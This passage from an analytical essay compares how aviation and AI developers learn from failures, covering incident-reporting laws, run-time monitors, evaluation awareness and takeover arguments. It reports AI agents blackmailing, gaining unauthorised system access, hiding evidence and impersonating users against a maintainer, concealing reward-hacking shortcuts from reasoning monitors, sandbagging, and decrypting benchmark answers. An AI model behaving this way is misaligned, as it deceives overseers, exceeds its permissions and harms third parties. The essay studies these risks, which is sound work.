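Anthropic and OpenAI have had different results from training models on documents about well-behaved AI. Anthropic found that training on documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AI characters cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a small model, the gains from such training lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same in realistic tests as one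 trained on documents about misaligned AI. Effects did appear in tests close to the subject of the documents, but they tended to disappear after the models were trained in reasoning.

The results may not contradict each other. The companies used different models and documents, and the later stage of Anthropic's experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so one would expect it to preserve the gains. Commercial models also undergo extensive reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive it.

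The blackmail case shows how a lesson can stop applying. Anthropic's chat-based safety training was good enough while people mostly used Claude for conversation, but not once Claude began to use tools, even though nobody had replaced the basic design. Downer's warning about aircraft changes that look minor applies here, but with AI, a new use alone can make old experience unreliable.

### Who has to report a failure?

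Several incidents in the summer of 2026 show how the loop works. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during security tests. Five days later AISI reported that AI agents in one of its tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people.

AISI stopped its riskiest security tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most testing about eight weeks after its report. This sequence is familiar in airline safety management.

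Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes part of what happened to poor operational security, which fits LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes. But it also identifies two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model convinces itself that what it is already inclined to do is justified, and a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both in earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. As with the 737 MAX after its first crash, the system was still running after people knew about the hazard.

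Anthropic planned to have METR review the incidents independently. That is better than Anthropic investigating alone, but METR depends on the company's cooperation. The NTSB doesn't need Boeing's permission to investigate an accident, and airlines must notify it immediately when one happens.

American states have started to require some reporting. The deadlines and requirements below for California and New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for Illinois come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the federal proposals.

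| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
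| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Proposed in Congress | A federal regulator that could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposed in Congress | A federal regulator whose approval developers would need before releasing an advanced model |
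| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | A federal regulator with evaluators inside AI companies, and developer liability for harm to others from a model's unintended actions |

The state laws mainly require companies to disclose information. None requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, as an aircraft maker must. California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into another company's computers during a test, without hurting anyone, could fall outside the definition. The aviation industry learns much of what it knows from events of that size, such as the JetBlue flight that led to the A320 recall.

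In California, AI incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish only anonymous summaries. This may encourage companies to be frank, as confidentiality does for pilots who report to NASA. But aviation also has public investigations, so other manufacturers can check their own aircraft for the faults they find.

All three federal proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, since it would also let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. However, most of its measures would not start for 18 months. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

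The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict or recall a general-purpose model, with enforcement powers due to begin in August 2026. Britain has no equivalent. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting, independent checks on safety claims and a power to stop among the gaps in British regulation. AISI is one of the most experienced testers in the world, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

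Supporters of regulation, such as Levy and Perl, also use the aviation analogy, and Higgins recommends that AI companies learn from how airlines share safety information. They read the history better, since regulation was part of aviation's learning loop before the first jet flew. LeCun's strongest answer is that most AI uses are much less dangerous than flying, so the same rules would be excessive. That is reasonable for a homework helper but harder to defend for agents that can hack into companies.

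### Neural networks in aircraft

Aviation regulators have their own version of the AI problem, because manufacturers want to put neural networks into aircraft, for instance to find the runway in a camera image or warn of another aircraft nearby. Regulators usually expect engineers to trace every piece of code in flight software back to a written requirement. But a trained network contains thousands or millions of numbers that no engineer chose, so engineers can trace little of it to a requirement.

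The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels: AI that assists a person, AI that works with a person as part of a team, and AI that acts largely on its own. EASA started with the first two levels, and its 2024 guidance on them assumes that a network has finished learning before approval. Developers must define the conditions in which the network will work, such as the range of weather, light and approach angles for a runway camera. They must then show that the training data cover those conditions and that the system can recognise when it is outside them. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on detailed specifications.

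The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out a gradual approach like the one LeCun recommends, but with the regulator deciding when to take the next step. The FAA wants to start with uses where a failure would do little harm and move to riskier ones as experience grows. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service and needs different methods of assurance. It also tells engineers to avoid treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and operate it.

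Mathematical proof can help with very small networks. Researchers developing ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, wanted to replace a table of more than two gigabytes with 45 neural networks that together took up less than three megabytes. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons in its hidden layers. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved that the networks had various desirable properties, such as giving the right kind of advice when another aircraft was far away. But these proofs covered only individual pieces of advice. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran simulated what would happen when a drone followed the advice from one moment to the next. They found situations that ended in a collision, even with perfect sensors and another aircraft that flew straight.

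Another approach is to certify a system around the network instead of the network itself. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and the standards body ASTM International has published a standard for it, F3269. The network controls the aircraft until a separate monitor detects that the aircraft is about to leave safe limits, and the monitor then switches control to a simple backup. With a runway-finding network, the monitor might compare the aircraft's path with its satellite position and order a climb if the two disagreed by too much. The engineers have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the backup work, and that the monitor always acts early enough, but they don't have to understand the network. American F-16 fighters already carry a system built on this principle, with a human pilot in the network's place. It takes over and pulls up if the pilot is about to fly into the ground,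 and it has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness.

The arrangement shares some weaknesses with ordinary redundancy. If the monitor and the network use the same faulty sensor, they can fail together. A monitor that intervenes wrongly can also be dangerous, as MCAS was.

Monitoring works best when engineers can define "unsafe" by a few measurable quantities, such as height and distance. Nobody has a comparable definition for a general-purpose agent that can write software, send email and spend money. Deleting a thousand files may be exactly what the user asked for, or it may be a disaster, and telling which requires understanding the task, so companies typically use one frontier model to monitor another. An aircraft's monitor can be certified because it is much simpler than the network it supervises, but an AI developer's monitor is often as complicated as the agent and may share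 its faults.

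## What happens when something is searching for ways to pass the tests?

A crack in a turbine blade may start where inspectors rarely look, but their inspection habits don't influence where it starts. Engineers could therefore assume that an aircraft that passed a good test would behave much the same in service. This assumption failed when a test left something out, as with the Comet, but even then the aircraft was not exploiting the omission.

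Adversarial optimization is a search for behaviour that defeats a safeguard or test. Metal fatigue in an aircraft involves no such search, but AI can involve one in several ways. People can search, as when a user tries hundreds of wordings until a chatbot gives forbidden advice. Training can also act as a search, because it strengthens whatever earns a good grade, including answers that only look safe. An AI system could also conduct the search itself, if it had a goal that its overseers would block.

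### One input in a million

Suppose a model has a flaw that appears only when a request has a particular combination of 20 yes-or-no features, such as being in French or mentioning a date. If ordinary requests have each feature half the time, independently of the others, the flaw affects one request in 2^20, or about one in a million. A developer who tries 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of seeing the flaw, and would need to try about three million for a 95% chance.

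Now suppose someone looking for the flaw can tell whether each change to the request brings the model slightly closer to failing. They can change one feature at a time, keep the changes that help, and reach the flaw in about 20 tries. If the flaw depended on 40 features, random testing would take more than three trillion requests, while the guided search would take about 40.

The example assumes a hint at every step. Without any hints, the search would do no better than chance. Real attackers usually get something in between. Training gives the search very good hints, because it scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model towards the ones that score well.

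The number of users helps LeCun's case up to a point. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users made one random request a week, the 20-feature flaw would show up more than 1,100 times a week, and OpenAI could repair it, but the 40-feature flaw would show up only about once in 18 years.

Engineers usually measure average-case safety, which counts each failure in proportion to how often its cause comes up:

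average failure rate = Σ p(x) × f(x)

Here p(x) is the share of all use that consists of input x, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails on that input and 0 if it doesn't. Worst-case safety requires f(x) to be 0 for every input. An attacker doesn't care how small p(x) is. The regulators' limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is an average, and we can't infer from it how safe an aircraft is when somebody on board wants it to crash.

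Nobody is likely to build a general-purpose AI that behaves well on every possible input, so strict worst-case safety is an unrealistic standard. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) focuses instead on "dangerous inputs", situations where an AI could go rogue and succeed. By Carlsmith's standard, a model that insults one user in a million could still be safe enough. But dangerous inputs rarely occur in ordinary use today, so they have almost no effect on a model's average performance.

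### Hijackers and cockpit doors

Aviation has had adversaries too. Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers seized or tried to seize more than 130 American aircraft, and many of the hijackers wanted to go to Cuba. In January 1973 the US government made airlines screen every passenger and search every carry-on bag. Hijackings of American aircraft fell from about 30 in 1972 to almost none in 1973. Screening probably wasn't the only cause, since Cuba agreed that February to prosecute hijackers or send them back.

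The men who hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001 got through that screening, partly because the rules allowed small knives. Airlines had also trained crews to cooperate, because earlier hijackers had mostly wanted to land somewhere and negotiate. This training was based on service experience and had saved lives, but it helped hijackers who meant to crash. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, while the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583. One reason for the difference is that the hijackers chose their targets.

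People learned quickly. Passengers on the fourth aircraft found out by phone what had happened to the others and fought back, and the plane crashed in a field instead of reaching its target. Regulators then required reinforced cockpit doors that lock from the inside.

On 24 March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings A320 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The cockpit door worked as intended. Its designers had given the crew outside an emergency code in case a pilot collapsed alone in the cockpit. They had also let the pilot inside refuse entry, because a hijacker might force someone to reveal the code. The design depended on the pilot inside wanting to protect the passengers.

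A similar crash had happened in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his co-pilot and crashed the aircraft in Namibia, killing 33 people. Even after that, many airlines outside the United States allowed a pilot to be alone in the cockpit. Within days of the Germanwings crash, Europe's regulator recommended having two people in the cockpit at all times, but it relaxed the advice the following year and German airlines later dropped the rule. Europe now relies more on psychological assessment before an airline hires a pilot, and on support programmes for pilots in difficulty.

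Refinement did work here, since hijackings are now rare and no one has repeated the 2001 attacks. But once engineers had a better alloy for turbine blades, the old failure mostly stayed solved, and security against attackers needs constant work. The American agency that screens passengers costs more than $10 billion a year and has to keep changing its rules as attackers change their methods. The defence against outsiders also gave an insider a new opportunity. And aviation had advantages that AI developers may lack. Its attackers were few, they were no cleverer than the people trying to stop them, and most had reason to fear the police.

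### Software that improves under attack

Computer security is a better example for LeCun's side, because its engineers face attackers every day and still make progress. Companies pay outsiders to find flaws in their software, then send a fix to every user. Cryptographers attack a new cipher before anyone relies on it. The US government chose the AES cipher in 2000 after a three-year public competition in which experts from many countries tried to break 15 candidates, and AES still protects much of the world's internet traffic. So repeated refinement can still work against an adversary, who may even speed it up by finding flaws that random testing misses.

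AI developers use the same method when they hire experts to attack a model before release. AISI's tests showed that some safeguards had become much harder to defeat, though none had proved unbeatable.

One difficulty is that a language model has no faulty line of code that developers can repair and then show to be fixed, as software engineers often can. Instead, they train the model on examples of the attack and hope it learns to resist similar ones. Another difficulty is that this training can make the model's remaining flaws harder to detect. Repairs to ordinary software don't normally have that effect, and security teams depend on eventually finding out about break-ins.

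### The software executive

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth gives an example in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). A software executive worried about errors offers developers a bonus for any change that reduces the number of error messages on his dashboard, and docks their pay for any change that increases it. The developers fix some of the errors, but they also stop the program from displaying a message when it detects a problem. The dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before, and over time this probably gets worse because nobody sees the new faults.

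Something similar may have happened before the Germanwings crash. Doctors had judged the co-pilot unfit to work, but he hid this from his employer. French investigators thought he probably feared losing his right to fly and his income. Grounding sick pilots protects passengers, but it also gives pilots a reason to hide illness.

Wentworth criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for making chatbots helpful and polite. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. If raters consistently overlook some kind of mistake, training does not discourage it, and may reinforce it if it makes answers more appealing. Neither the model nor the developer has to intend to deceive anyone. Wentworth points out that this can happen even with weak models, since it only requires raters to miss the mistake consistently.

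He partly agrees with LeCun. He writes that if repeated trial and repair can handle alignment, people will probably survive, because they can fix the problems they see. But he thinks RLHF is unusually bad because it makes it harder for people to find out what went wrong. A company might notice an early warning, train until it disappears, and have no way of knowing whether the training removed the cause.

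The flattering version of GPT-4o is partly an example of this. OpenAI had started training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and it thought this had contributed to the flattery. But users noticed the fault within days. Wentworth would presumably say that this flattery was crude enough to notice and that a subtler version might have lasted. That is plausible, but no list of discovered faults could refute it.

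Wentworth raises the objection to his own argument that real organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, and humanity is still here. He replies that it was hard to wipe out humanity with the abilities people had in the twentieth century. That is true, but it means his argument depends largely on how much damage a hidden fault could do. For faults that can do only limited damage, his argument implies unpleasant surprises followed by repairs, which is roughly what happened in aviation.

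### A training run at Google

In October 2026 Google published evidence that training can hide a fault in this way. Developers can read a model's written reasoning to see whether it plans to take a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading. In one training run, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well as to the solution. The model could therefore score better by not mentioning a shortcut, whether or not it took one.

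The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms in the reasoning that suggest a shortcut | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

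The problem had probably grown by about a quarter, but anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. The number of unmentioned shortcuts grew faster than their share because the total number of shortcuts was also rising. If the 26% is a fair estimate of that rise, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

In a comparable Google run, the grading did not have access to the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. So the model in the penalized run probably stopped mentioning shortcuts because of the penalty, not because it learned to write less as it improved.

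This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any model it released. At the end, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts. Training reduced certain words because they were penalized, which doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

LeCun could fairly count this as a success for engineering, since Google found the mistake, measured its effect and published the result. But Google could measure the effect only because it could also detect shortcuts by examining the solutions. If a model's work becomes too hard for its developers to check, they may have only the model's own account of it.

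Some evidence also suggests that newer models cheat less. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on tests designed to tempt a model, compared with about 30% for the next best model.

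At first peralice suspected that the 10% was too high, because the model's descriptions of its solutions made the grader's cheating flags look like errors. Closer inspection showed that those descriptions misstated numbers in the model's own code. On one task, the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that it was in a benchmark. Peralice calls these quick experiments very tentative. They suggest real progress on ordinary cheating, though the cheating that remains may be harder to find.

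### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI, now heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In Toronto that November, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *Sock puppets*). He meant that AI systems with goals of their own would control what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He put the odds at roughly even if development continues at full speed (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

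Christiano gave his reason in a statement on joining OpenAI's board, quoted in the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). Developers train AI agents to obtain as much reward as possible. Christiano wrote that people had long thought this might, in theory, motivate an agent to undermine human control, acquire power and resources, and cover its tracks. He thinks recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical.

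Suppose training produces an agent that cares about its score. While people control the scoring and can catch it cheating, the agent gets the best score by doing good work, so every test gives a reassuring result. If the agent becomes able to fool the people who score it, or to take control of the scoring, good work is no longer its best strategy. Watching for a change in its goal would not help, because the goal has not changed, and the earlier tests would have covered only the period when good behaviour brought the best score.

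In Toronto, Christiano described an AISI test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software project to complete a challenge, but the project's maintainer obstructed it. The agent hid evidence, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued in its favour, and broke into the maintainer's email. Field uses the incident to illustrate how AI systems learn to game their grading.

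The incident is good evidence that an agent can work against a person who is in its way and try to hide what it's doing. It's weaker evidence that agents want power for themselves, because this one was trying to finish a task somebody had given it. Christiano's three-year estimate also depends on his forecast of how fast AI will improve. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Someone who expects much slower progress could accept his account of training and still reject his dates.

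According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that removing faults in the scoring and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. Gibbs (2026) writes in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano wants companies to stop training larger and more capable models until they can slow down reliably in an emergency.

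### Would an AI want power?

LeCun thinks the idea that an AI would work against its overseers rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. In a 2023 interview with TIME, he said that the people who want to lead are mostly not the most intelligent. He gave orangutans as an example of clever animals that have no desire to dominate because they don't live in hierarchical groups. The example is imperfect, since adult male orangutans do fight over mates. LeCun thinks people want to dominate because they evolved to, and that an AI has no such history.

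This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a sufficiently clever machine will automatically want to rule, but his critics' argument does not need that assumption. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction from Yudkowsky's institute, argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and that with today's methods those goals would very probably be the wrong ones. Power is useful for almost any goal. A chess program with no wish to dominate still takes its opponent's queen because that helps it win.

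LeCun's point about evolution can also be used against him. If evolution gave some animals a drive to dominate because dominance led to more offspring, reinforcement learning could give an AI a similar drive when gaining control leads to higher scores. Whether it does depends on the tasks and on how well developers grade them. An AI trained only to answer questions would get little practice at acquiring resources, but an agent trained to complete long projects might get a lot.

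Sceptics reply that people have been predicting power-seeking AI for decades and that it has mostly not appeared. Over billions of conversations, chatbots have made many mistakes and often flattered users, but they have never tried to seize control of anything important. If the theory had predicted such attempts by now, their absence would count against it.

This is some evidence, particularly against the view that every goal-directed system would resist its users from the beginning. It is weaker evidence against Christiano, who argues that an agent will behave well until it can gain from behaving badly, since today's models could not have taken over anything important if they had tried. But a theory that predicts good behaviour until the disaster is hard to test, so its supporters should tell sceptics what earlier sign would show that the theory is wrong.

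Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published a method in 2026 for finding out whether training makes a model care about its grader. They took copies of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and trained each one further on invented documents that described what its grader liked and what somebody else, such as the user, liked. Then they measured whom each copy tried to please. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers have published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect that Apollo and OpenAI had reported. One failed replication on a model much smaller than the frontier ones doesn't settle much, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not always produce a reward-seeker.

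*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a related Apollo Research project with contributors from OpenAI and Anthropic, measures which training pressures make a bad trait more common. Whittle's engineers made similar progress when they learned to predict which speeds would make a part vibrate. Developers have an advantage that airlines never had with hijackers, because they design the training themselves. If they can find the pressure that leads a model to hide its faults, they can remove it.

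Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI could have motives quite unlike a person's and still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. This reply to Yudkowsky's side doesn't depend on AI being harmless by nature. Developers would not have to copy human values perfectly into a machine, but they would still need good reason to believe that it would behave safely when it had a real chance to do otherwise.

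### Do built-in objectives escape the problem?

As an alternative to language models, LeCun proposes a machine that plans its actions and rejects any plan it predicts will break a guardrail. This would remove some of the pressure that worries Wentworth. If engineers wrote the guardrails directly, the machine would not learn to be safe from human ratings, so it would be less likely to learn the raters' blind spots.

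But the machine would search for a plan every time it made a decision, and each search would test its guardrails. Suppose that one candidate plan in 10,000 is dangerous but passes the check because the machine predicts its effects wrongly. A planner that compares 100 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one of these, while a planner that compares a million will find about 100. The planner then chooses the plan that scores best on its objective, and dangerous plans often score better because precautions take time and effort. So a more powerful search could make the same guardrail less safe, even though harming people is not one of the machine's goals.

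LeCun would probably answer that a better machine also predicts better, so the number of wrongly approved plans should fall. Engineers could also add a margin of safety and have the machine reject any plan whose effects it cannot predict confidently. These measures are sensible and might be enough for a household robot. But they work only if the predictions improve at least as fast as the search, and if the machine can tell when its predictions are unreliable. Neither follows from the design, so developers would have to test for both.

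LeCun compares guardrails to laws for people, but people search laws for loopholes too. Companies pay tax lawyers to find arrangements that obey the wording of a law while defeating its purpose, and legislatures close a loophole after somebody has used it. Closing loopholes afterward works tolerably well because governments can usually find out what a company did and are strong enough to make it stop. A superintelligent planner would be much better at finding loopholes than the people writing its rules. They would need help from other AI systems, like the "smart AI police" LeCun described to Fridman, and that help would be much less useful if those systems shared the planner's blind spots.

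## What would a test flight for AI be?

Before an airliner carries its first passengers, test pilots fly it for months in increasingly difficult conditions. To follow aviation's example, an AI developer would need a trial that is safe for everyone but still shows how the system will behave in real use.

### From the taxiway to the dive

Engineers start by running the engines and other systems on a parked aircraft. Pilots then taxi it, first slowly and then almost fast enough to take off. The first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit of the airfield and a landing, as Michael O'Connor, a former US Air Force flight test engineer, explains in *Breaking Defense*. The Boeing 787's first flight, in December 2009, lasted about three hours, with only two pilots on board. A small crew limits the deaths in a crash, and makers prefer to fly over water or empty land. Sensors all over the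 aircraft record loads, temperatures and vibration, and engineers on the ground follow the most important readings by radio.

Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads in which it can fly safely. Testers begin in the middle, where they trust their calculations most, and move towards the edges in small steps.

Increasing speed in small steps helps testers detect dangers such as flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the passing air and can tear off a wing or tail within seconds. At each new speed, they shake the wing and measure how quickly the vibration dies away. If it lasts longer each time, they can estimate the speed at which flutter would begin and stay well below it. Flutter sometimes starts abruptly, so they take even smaller steps near the limit.

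Eventually the pilots dive the aircraft faster than any airline may fly it, and stall it on purpose. In October 1963 the prototype of the BAC One-Eleven, a British jet with its tailplane on top of its fin, stalled, and the crew could not recover because disturbed air from the wing had made the controls on the tail almost useless. All seven people on board died. The makers added a device that pushes the nose down before such a stall can develop, and airlines began flying the One-Eleven in 1965.

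Test flights can still miss faults that take a long time to appear. The 787's 20-month test programme did not reveal how often the plane's batteries would fail. But ordinary airline flights stay well inside the range of speeds and loads that test pilots have already covered.

### A wing in a tunnel

Results from test flights carry over to passenger service because the same physics applies. Passengers add weight, which testers can imitate with barrels of water, but they don't otherwise affect how air flows over the wing.

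Engineers can even learn about a full-size wing from a small model. In 1883 Osborne Reynolds, a professor in Manchester, showed that one ratio governs whether water in a pipe flows smoothly or breaks up into eddies. The same ratio, now called the Reynolds number, applies to air around a wing:

Re = ρvL / μ

Here ρ is the density of the air, v is its speed, L is the distance from the front of the wing to the back, and μ is the air's viscosity, or resistance to flow. If two wings have the same shape and Reynolds number, air flows around them in the same pattern, at least well below the speed of sound.

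A one-twentieth-scale model tested in the same air and at the same speed as the full-size aircraft has a Reynolds number 20 times too low. Blowing the air 20 times faster would correct this, but the flow would be supersonic and behave differently. In the early 1920s, US government engineers at Langley, Virginia, built a wind tunnel inside a steel tank and raised the pressure to 20 atmospheres. This made the air about 20 times denser but hardly changed its viscosity, so the model's Reynolds number matched the full-size aircraft's.

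For jets, engineers also have to match the Mach number, the speed divided by the speed of sound. Tunnel tests of the Lockheed C-141, a military transport of the 1960s, matched the Mach number but not the Reynolds number. On the real wing, the shock wave formed further back than engineers had predicted from the tests, which changed the loads. But they knew which number they had failed to match, and some later tunnels match both by using nitrogen chilled to below −150 °C.

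### Kites and sand

The Wright brothers learned most of what they needed to know before they added an engine. *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, from The Roots of Progress, describes how they set out to avoid the fate of Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer who died in a crash in 1896. They decided to solve control first, because if the motor fails in an aircraft the pilot can steer, the aircraft only descends slowly. They flew their gliders from the ground like kites, and when they went up themselves, they stayed low over soft sand.

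The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than published tables predicted. That autumn they built a wooden wind tunnel about six feet long and tested some 200 small wing shapes in it. They used the measurements to design a new glider, which they flew hundreds of times in 1902 until they could control it reliably. They added an engine only after that. Their powered aircraft flew on 17 December 1903, nine days after a rival machine by Samuel Langley crashed into the Potomac. Langley had more money and had started earlier, but he had concentrated on engine power before working out how to control the aircraft.

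The Wrights had no adequate theory and learned by trial and error, as LeCun can point out. They made most of their errors with kites, gliders and model wings in a wind tunnel, and what they learned carried over to powered flight because the same physical laws applied. Even so, Orville crashed during a demonstration in 1908, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge.

### Small models and mock offices

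The closest AI equivalent of a wing in a tunnel is a small model. Before an expensive training run, a developer trains several small models and measures the loss of each, a score for how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss usually falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as the computing power C increases:

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

The developer finds a, b and the floor L∞ by fitting the curve to the small models. If b is 0.05, using ten times the computing power cuts the loss above the floor by about 11%. OpenAI used this method to predict GPT-4's loss accurately from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much computing power.

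A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over a large body of text, which is little help in predicting particular abilities. In one test in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of its result. Larger models had been getting worse at this test, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right. A lower loss also doesn't mean that a model is more honest. Engineers use the Reynolds number to predict when two flows will be alike, but nobody has found a similar number for predicting when a small model and a large one will behave alike.

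Capability tests are more like running an engine on the ground. They measure what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. A low score is reassuring whatever the model's motives, because a model that can't break into a company's network won't do so. But the score has to reflect the model's best work. Users may later find better prompts or tools, and a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. High scores can mislead too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised that it was taking a web research test and decrypted the answers.

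Once a model is capable of serious harm, developers have to find out what it will choose to do. They often put it in a simulated environment, such as the fictional company where Claude blackmailed an executive. This can expose a bad tendency before anyone gets hurt, but it predicts real behaviour only if the model would treat a real company the same way. Real internet access makes a test more realistic, but agents in one AISI test used it to act against real people.

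A limited release to real users exposes faults that nobody thought to test for. Having fewer users makes failures rarer but no less serious, because an agent with internet access can do as much damage for its first user as for its millionth. Limiting what an agent may do would be closer to the pilot's cautious steps. A developer might let it read files but not delete them, for example, and extend its permissions gradually. O'Connor recommends defining this kind of envelope for AI, but warns that it may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's and may keep changing if the system continues to learn.

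### Can models tell a test from real use?

Unlike a wing in a wind tunnel, frontier models can often tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses it as a limit on the company's fixed safety tests.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured evaluation awareness, the ability to tell tests from real use, in 12 models. They collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each record came from. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than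 their predecessors. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

A model that can pick out records of tests when asked may not think about testing during its own work. In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of how o3, one of its reasoning models, developed the habit of thinking about testing. During a stage of training meant only to make o3 more capable, before any safety training, the share of safety tests in which it wrote that someone was testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

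In one scenario in the study, o3 learned that a high score on a set of questions would block its release, while in another version a low score would. Signs of evaluation awareness increased during training only when a high score would block release, which gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose. So evaluation awareness seems to depend on what the model stands to gain, and it can grow without anyone training for it. It did not make o3 behave better overall, since the rate of misbehaviour was about the same at the end of this stage of training as at the beginning.

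Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness that it is being evaluated affects its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that a model acted covertly against its instructions more often when this awareness was removed, and less often when it was added. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Knecht et al., 2026) reports that adding or removing thoughts about being evaluated in open models' written reasoning changed their answers little or not at all.

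An OpenAI experiment may help to explain the difference. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real situations. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured made a large one. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. A model that believes a test measures persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect when working for a customer.

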